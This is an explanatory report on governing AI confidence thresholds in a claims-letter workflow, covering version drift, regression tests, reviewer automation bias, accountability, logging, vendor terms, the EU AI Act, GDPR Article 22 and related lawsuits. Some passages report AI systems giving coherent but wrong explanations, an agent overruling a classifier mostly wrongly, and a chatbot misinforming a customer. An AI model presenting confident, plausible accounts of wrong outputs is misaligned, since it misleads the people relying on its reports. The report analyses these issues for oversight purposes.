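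Tests of the method covered self-reported confidence, among other scores. When two models labeled interview transcripts and GPT-5.2 stood in for the human auditor, the share of escaped errors stayed close to the target. The proof assumes that the auditor is always right.

### What changes a score without notice?

Model updates are the best-documented reason that a score stops working. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of several models scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The scores measured quality, not confidence, but a cutoff turned them into decisions in the same way. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed 33% of the decisions at a fixed cutoff, and recalibration reduced that to 19%.

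After a small update, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although the previous version had spread them out. The new version still wrote a sensible, specific explanation for each proposal, so a manager reading the explanations would have had no reason to worry. On code reviews, the same update did not harm the model's ability to discriminate. A vendor's general test results are therefore a poor guide to how an update will affect a particular company's scores.

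Newer models may also need different prompts. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) warned models that they had been overconfident and had them argue both sides before answering. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full method cut calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. The newer flagship models kept their accuracy under these instructions, but older models became significantly less accurate.

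A model's behavior can change under the same name. In August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17.

According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the following spring Anthropic limited the length of its programming tool's replies by adding a line to the tool's instructions. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression, but after users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. The line was live for four days. Two earlier changes, a lower default for reasoning effort and a caching bug, had been degrading the same product since March. Because the three changes affected different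 users at different times, the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

The surrounding software can break a score too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a tool that read old annotation files and gave every imported label a confidence of 1.0. A similar default in the letter sorter would automatically process every letter with a missing score.

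New customers and new kinds of letters can raise the error rate without any technical change. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.5% of automated letters about car insurance and 8% of those about a new travel policy. If travel letters grow from 5% to 25% of automated letters, the overall error rate rises from about 0.9% to 2.4%. The population stability index might not detect this, since travel letters could have the same spread of scores as the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a similar illustration, in which a model's accuracy stays at 90% while its calibration error grows from 3% to 15%.

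### Testing a change before relying on it

A company can pin a version by requesting a dated model instead of the newest one. This prevents most unexpected changes, but vendors eventually retire old versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also warns that some vendors may change the model behind a pinned name, for example by switching to a compressed one to save money. The paper proposes tracking token probabilities to detect such changes cheaply, but only 23% of the services reachable through one large marketplace returned those probabilities.

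The other basic tool is a fixed regression set, a collection of old letters with settled categories that the company runs through every new version. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of cases whose treatment changes:

$$D = P\bigl(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr)$$

For the letters, $g$ is either "automate" or "escalate". If 40 of 1,000 test letters switch streams, $D$ is 0.04, and someone should read those 40. The company should first run the old version twice to see how many letters switch by chance. It also has to check the categories separately, since a letter can stay in the automated stream and get a different, wrong label.

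Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 model calls and making three checks in order. First, if more than half the scores have the same value, or good and bad cases barely differ in score, the company shouldn't use the new version. Second, if the ranking of cases changed by more than it does between two runs of one version, old and new scores aren't comparable, so the company should rescore its cases or keep the old version. Third, if only the level of the scores changed, recalibration is enough. They set the exact limits by convention, but the order is sensible because recalibration can't separate cases that all have the same score.

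A small test set can reveal that scores have moved but badly understate the effect. On 48 fixed proposals, the switch to GPT-5.5 changed 12.5% of the decisions, compared with 33% on the larger pool. A fixed set also becomes outdated, so RADE pairs it with fresh cases.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that an improvement in one area can't hide a failure in another. In their small manual trial, code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, although a few runs can't rule out chance.

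For the claim letters, the triggers for a new test could be:

| What happened | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to edit the prompt | Run both prompts on the fixed set before the edit goes live |
| The vendor announces a new version | Run the fixed set and a fresh labeled sample, then set the threshold again |
| The vendor might have changed something unannounced | Run 50 fixed letters every day and compare the scores |
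| A new product, form or customer group arrives | Send those letters to staff until they pass their own test |
| Coverage moves by more than five points in a month | Check 300 extra automated letters |

Chance alone would move coverage by only about one point in a month with 10,000 letters, so a five-point change has some other cause, though it may be harmless.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which is to suspend a system whenever the provider releases a new version and restore it only after revalidation. This makes sense for a change the company discovers afterward, but for an announced change, it is better to test the new version alongside the old one and switch once it passes. Sometimes a vendor withdraws the old version before the tests are done. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it,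 and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. For the letters, that could mean a threshold of 0.99 and twice as many random checks.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to make certain changes to an AI medical device without a new application if the agency approved a plan for them when it authorized the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the specific changes, the methods for developing and testing them (with acceptance criteria fixed in advance), and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency recommends including only a few changes, each of which the manufacturer can verify. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. The guidance is not binding,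 and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers committed in advance to reject the update if it might be more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version, then tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

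| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed easily. It kept version 1 for the patients with no lung capacity measurement, about a tenth of the group. Most of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The evidence that version 2 is no worse than version 1 is stronger than the evidence that it's better.

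The claims company could copy the procedure but would need a smaller margin. A 10-point margin would let the accuracy of its automated stream fall from 99% to 89%. Half a point would be more reasonable, though ruling out a loss that small takes thousands of labeled letters.

These plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this limitation in discussing a European proposal to adopt them. The problem is more serious for a company that rents its model, because the vendor decides what changes and when. The company's plan has to specify how it will respond to changes it didn't choose.

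### Can the reviewers see the errors?

Audits can miss errors because checkers who see the model's answer tend to accept it, a habit called automation bias. This is easy to do when 99 letters in 100 are right. Suppose clerks overlook 30% of the errors in their sample. If the true error rate rises to 3%, they will record about 2.1%, and the chance that they find the seven errors needed to trigger an alarm falls from 80% to 44%.

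Hiding the model's category removes this temptation, but clerks also make mistakes. If the model is wrong on 1% of letters and clerks on 2%, as in the shadow run, they will disagree on about nine letters in 300. Counting every disagreement as a model error would set off the alarm in about 80% of normal months, so someone senior has to settle the disagreements first.

The company can measure how often its clerks catch errors by planting letters it knows are miscategorized in the checks where clerks see the assigned category. Planting 20 a month would give it 100 after five months. If clerks caught 70 of them, their detection rate would be 70%, give or take nine points, and the company could divide the audited error rate by 0.7 to estimate the true one. The measured detection rate may be too high, because planting errors makes them more common than usual and may keep clerks more alert.

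A second AI model is not a safe replacement for the clerks. In the fraud experiment, the agent overruled a simpler classifier in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six. It often gave a coherent explanation even when it was wrong.

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose they can read 5,800 letters a month, enough for 5,000 escalated letters and 300 random checks, with room for 500 more. If an update makes the model less confident and coverage falls from 50% to 40%, the model escalates another 1,000 letters a month and the backlog grows by 500 a month. Managers will be tempted to drop the random checks, since nobody is waiting for those results, or to lower the threshold. Either choice weakens control just after the model has changed.

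### When should the company stop automating?

The alarm at seven errors shows that something has probably changed. It doesn't follow that people should take over. At the costs used earlier to set the threshold, automation stays cheaper than review until 4.5% of the automated letters are wrong. A stream with 3% errors needs attention, but sending all of it to staff would cost more than the errors do. The company could use two limits:

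| Errors in 300 checks | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Continue |
| 7 to 13 | Alert the claims supervisor the same day, check 300 more letters within a week, and raise the threshold if the errors are near it |
| 14 or more | Suspend automation and start the fallback |

A stream with 3% errors would reach the second limit by chance in about 7% of months. Some errors should trigger a response even if they happen only once. A single missed deadline is enough reason to add that type of letter to the list that always goes to staff. The alert should go to someone who can switch the system off without asking the manager whose backlog it reduces.

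An organization can suspend automation for some scores and keep it for others. In Deng's system, people take over only the letters in score ranges that lack enough recent evidence. The company can keep automating letters that score above 0.99 if they still pass their own audit.

The fallback could be the previous model version. The company should store it with its own prompt and threshold, because Hsiao's results suggest that instructions written for a new model can make an older one less accurate. The company also needs to check periodically that the vendor still offers that version. If no tested version is available, the letters go to staff.

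In this example, 5,000 letters would arrive during a two-week suspension and staff could read only 2,900, even with no random checks to do. Clearing the backlog of 2,100 would take more than four months at the spare capacity of 500 letters a month. Tired or hurried reviewers also make more mistakes, so a full suspension could leave claimants worse off than a faulty model would. The company needs temporary staff it can call on, or a rule that puts urgent letters first and lets changes of address wait.

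According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests in its November framework that banks document and test their arrangements for suspension, continuity and recovery when a system is more consequential or autonomous. The claims company could test its arrangements by switching off automation for one ordinary day each quarter. Staff would get about 480 letters instead of 240, and the supervisor would count how many were still unread that evening.

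## Who is accountable when the score lets an error through?

An organization that acts on an AI confidence score usually has to answer for the errors it lets through, even if another company built the model. Vendors' contracts tend to limit what the vendors pay for such errors. In Europe, the company that produces a score can also have legal duties. Inside the organization, nobody is clearly responsible unless managers assign the work before something goes wrong.

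### Four jobs to assign by name

Suppose the claims company uses a threshold of 0.95. The model files a letter about a court deadline as a change of address, with a confidence score of 0.96, so nobody reads the letter. The missed deadline costs $5,000.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the 2011 bank guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. It suggests asking whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". Naming a committee doesn't count. A confidence threshold also needs an auditor, and it needs an approver because anyone who can edit a prompt can change which cases people see.

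| Job | Duties | At the claims company |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Decides how the company uses the score, sets the error limit, answers for the results | Operations manager |
| Validator | Tests the system before launch and after changes | Statistician from another department |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses changes to the threshold, prompt or model version | Claims supervisor |
| Auditor | Confirms that the others did their jobs and that the monthly random checks took place | Internal audit or an outside firm |

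A small firm can make one person both validator and approver, but it shouldn't let the owner approve threshold changes, since the owner benefits from a shorter queue.

Responsibility for the deadline letter depends on how it got through. If someone edited the prompt without approval, that person is responsible. If the validator's test sample contained no court letters, the validator should have noticed. If the random checks stopped in July, the owner has to explain why. If a later review missed that they had stopped, the auditor has to explain that too.

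The system may also have worked as planned. With 5,000 automated letters a month and an accepted error rate of 1%, the owner expected about 50 errors a month. Nobody broke a rule, but the owner still has to explain why court letters weren't among those always sent to staff. The claimant's loss is the same either way, so the company shouldn't make compensation depend on finding an employee at fault.

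### What to record about each decision

An investigator can answer these questions only if the software recorded the details at the time.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The text the model received | Whether a bad scan caused the error |
| The model's output | What it actually answered, since a rerun may give a different answer |
| The reported score and any corrected score | Whether the correction formula let the letter through |
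| The threshold that day | Whether the letter would have gone to staff a week earlier |
| Versions of the model, prompt and correction formula | Which change came before the error |
| The reviewer and their decision, or a note that nobody reviewed the letter | Whether a person could have caught it |

Suppose the log shows that the letter actually scored 0.92, and that a manager had lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 a week earlier. The company can then list every letter that passed because of the change. In the test sample used earlier to choose a threshold, a fifth of all letters scored between 0.90 and 0.95, and a quarter of those were wrong. At that rate, staff would reread about 460 letters and should find about 115 errors. If the log didn't include the old threshold, the company might correct only this letter and miss the other errors.

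The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to record events automatically, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs are for, so a company could dispute whether it must record the threshold.

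Six months may be too short for claims, because a customer may not discover a missed deadline until a year later. But the letters contain personal data, and EU data protection law forbids keeping such data in identifiable form longer than necessary. The company can reduce this conflict by keeping the letter in the claim file, which already has a retention period, and logging only its reference number.

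### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Her term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in industry.

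A confidence threshold can make several people accountable for errors they had little chance of catching. Suppose a company names one supervisor as the "human on the loop" for 7,000 automated letters a month and gives her an hour a day to review them. That is about 333 letters a working day, or 11 seconds each. She couldn't catch many errors at that pace, but if a claimant's lawyer asked who was in charge, the file would have her name in it.

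Clerks who check letters face a milder version of the problem. If a clerk normally catches 70% of errors and a month's sample contains three, he will miss about one. Disciplining him for that miss would punish him for doing his job as well as anyone can expect.

The AI Act contains a partial remedy. Users of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The supplier must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

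Formal authority means little if employees get into trouble for using it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that in 2023 naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted patients' rehabilitation stays to fall within 1% of the number of days an algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so employees could hardly exercise independent judgment.

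It is fair to hold a reviewer partly responsible for an error if they could have prevented it with the information, time and authority they had. Exempting reviewers altogether would give them little reason to read carefully. If the reviewer could not have prevented the error, the investigation should move to whoever set the workload or the threshold.

### What can a company expect from its vendor?

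In the documentation described earlier, the vendors don't promise how often an output with a given score will be right, and Box and Microsoft leave customers to set or test their own thresholds. That is reasonable up to a point, since the vendor hasn't seen the customer's letters.

The customer also bears most of the cost of errors. According to American Banker's piece, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the claims company pays five cents a letter, the cap is $6,000, which covers 30 errors at $200 each. At a threshold of 0.90, the company had 560 errors a month, so the cap would cover less than two days' errors. Insurance may not cover the rest, because since January 2026 standard clauses have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

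A customer can still ask for terms that make errors easier to prevent and trace:

- a dated model version in every response, with no changes under the same name
- 90 days' notice before the vendor retires a version, with the old and new versions both available for testing
- a statement of whether the vendor fitted the score to outcomes
- logs and technical help when the customer investigates an error
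- the same commitments from the vendor's own suppliers

The last item matters because a claims company may buy software from a vendor that rents its model from another company. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that US bank examiners have been asking whether vendors' subcontractors meet the bank's own governance and security standards.

A sensible vendor wouldn't guarantee accuracy on letters it has never seen, but it could agree to a test. For example, if a new version makes more than 12 errors on 2,000 agreed letters that pass the threshold, the customer could stay on the old version or leave without penalty. A customer that spends $500 a month probably can't negotiate any of this, but it can choose a vendor whose standard terms include dated versions. Otherwise, it has to rely on its own random checks.

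### Supplier and user under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which supplies a system, from the "deployer", which uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must ensure that it is appropriately accurate and state its level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output. The provider must also have a written accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

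These articles don't mention calibration. A provider could declare that its system is right 95% of the time overall without saying how often it is right when it reports a confidence score of 0.90. The duty to help deployers interpret the output arguably covers this, but no article requires it explicitly.

A deployer can also become a provider. If a bank uses a general-purpose language model to decide whether applicants are creditworthy, the bank has given the system a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank should check the vendor's terms for that restriction before it builds anything.

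For remote biometric identification, the Act goes further and generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, even if the confidence score is 0.99. Member states can relax this requirement for law enforcement and border control. Laws rarely set the amount of human review this directly.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists exam scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk. A tool that only sorts letters for a car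 insurer probably isn't high-risk, so its owner may never have these duties.

### Is removing human review an automated decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

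The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

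The EU court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with insufficient scores. The EU court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

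Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling goes. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, found it less clear that a score is a decision. Mondaq asked what it means in practice for a lender to "draw strongly" on a score. Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024) reported in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that European regulators had already indicated the ruling might apply to other industries.

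No court seems to have ruled on whether the SCHUFA judgment applies to confidence scores used to skip human review, so the arguments below are inferences from that judgment.

The case for applying Article 22 starts with the court's broad reading of "decision", which includes acts that affect a person in many ways. Banks followed SCHUFA's score in almost all cases, and a company's software follows a threshold in every case. The score also determines whether a person reviews the claim, and Article 22 protects human involvement. The gap in protection could reappear if the vendor says it only supplies the score and the customer says it can't explain the score.

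The SCHUFA ruling may not extend to confidence scores, however. SCHUFA's score predicted whether a person would pay, which the GDPR calls profiling. A score of 0.96 on a letter rates the model's answer, not the claimant's character, health or finances. Article 22 isn't limited to profiling, but the court relied on the profiling when it found that the process was automated. A low SCHUFA score also led to a refusal, whereas a low confidence score gets the letter more human attention. Sorting a letter into the right queue rarely has a significant effect on anyone.

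Whether Article 22 applies probably depends on what happens after the letter passes. If the system automatically denies the claim, the denial is an automated decision with significant effects, so Article 22 applies whether or not it also covers the score. If the system only sorts the letter and a person decides the claim, Article 22 probably doesn't cover the score unless the sorting causes a significant delay.

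The SCHUFA ruling matters most when a person approves the model's decisions but may rely heavily on its score. Suppose clerks must approve every denial the model recommends, and they see its confidence score. They reverse 20% of the recommended denials that score below 0.90 but only 0.5% of those above it. A court could find that the score plays a determining role in the second group. Showing that those denials were nearly all correct may not help the company, because the court in SCHUFA looked at how closely banks followed the score, not at whether it was accurate. The company would have better evidence if it planted wrong denials among the real ones and the clerks caught most of them.

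The ruling's effect on vendors is less certain. Lölfing and Boardman stress in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency itself makes the automated decision. But SCHUFA was a controller under the GDPR, meaning it decided why and how to use personal data. An AI vendor that processes letters on a customer's instructions is usually only a processor, so most of the duties would stay with the customer.

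### Giving people reasons

In 2025 the EU court ruled on explanations of automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of such a check. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* reports that the court reaffirmed its earlier *SCHUFA* ruling. An expert in the case had argued for extensive disclosure, including the value of each factor in the woman's case and a list of other consumers scored under the same rules.

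The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. The company could meet this duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complicated formula. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score and a free account where people can check it, according to PwC Legal.

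US lenders have a similar duty, whether or not software made the decision. Under Regulation B, an applicant who is refused credit can get the specific principal reasons, and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" doesn't count as one. A confidence score would be an even worse reason, because it doesn't describe the applicant.

Giving reasons for a decision can also reveal errors in an automated stream. Suppose a model reads the income on a payslip as $2,400 a month instead of $4,200 and reports a confidence of 0.97, so nobody checks it. The bank refuses the loan and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The applicant may suspect a mistake but can't be sure. If the letter also says that the bank recorded an income of $2,400 and would have approved the loan at $3,000, she can see the error at once. Including the extracted value takes almost no effort. Random checks are still needed, because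 many people don't read such letters or don't object to them.

### Two disputes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which a British Columbia tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$800. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve a confidence score. But if other courts also ask about reasonable care, a company's validation records will be its main evidence.

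The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is much larger, and its claims are still allegations. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care. His estate, the lead plaintiff, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The proposed class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions, much as SCHUFA said of its scores.

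Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that by late September 2026 the case had survived a major challenge and the company had been forced to turn over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In a separate case against Cigna, the complaint alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, which would make their review a formality.

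News reports often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on appeals. It alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those denials were reversed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. As with the Texas rescores, the cases that people challenge aren't a random sample. A reversal may also rest on documents that the insurer didn't have at first.

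Across the whole market, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That is over 300,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all denials, not counting any wrong denials that nobody appealed.
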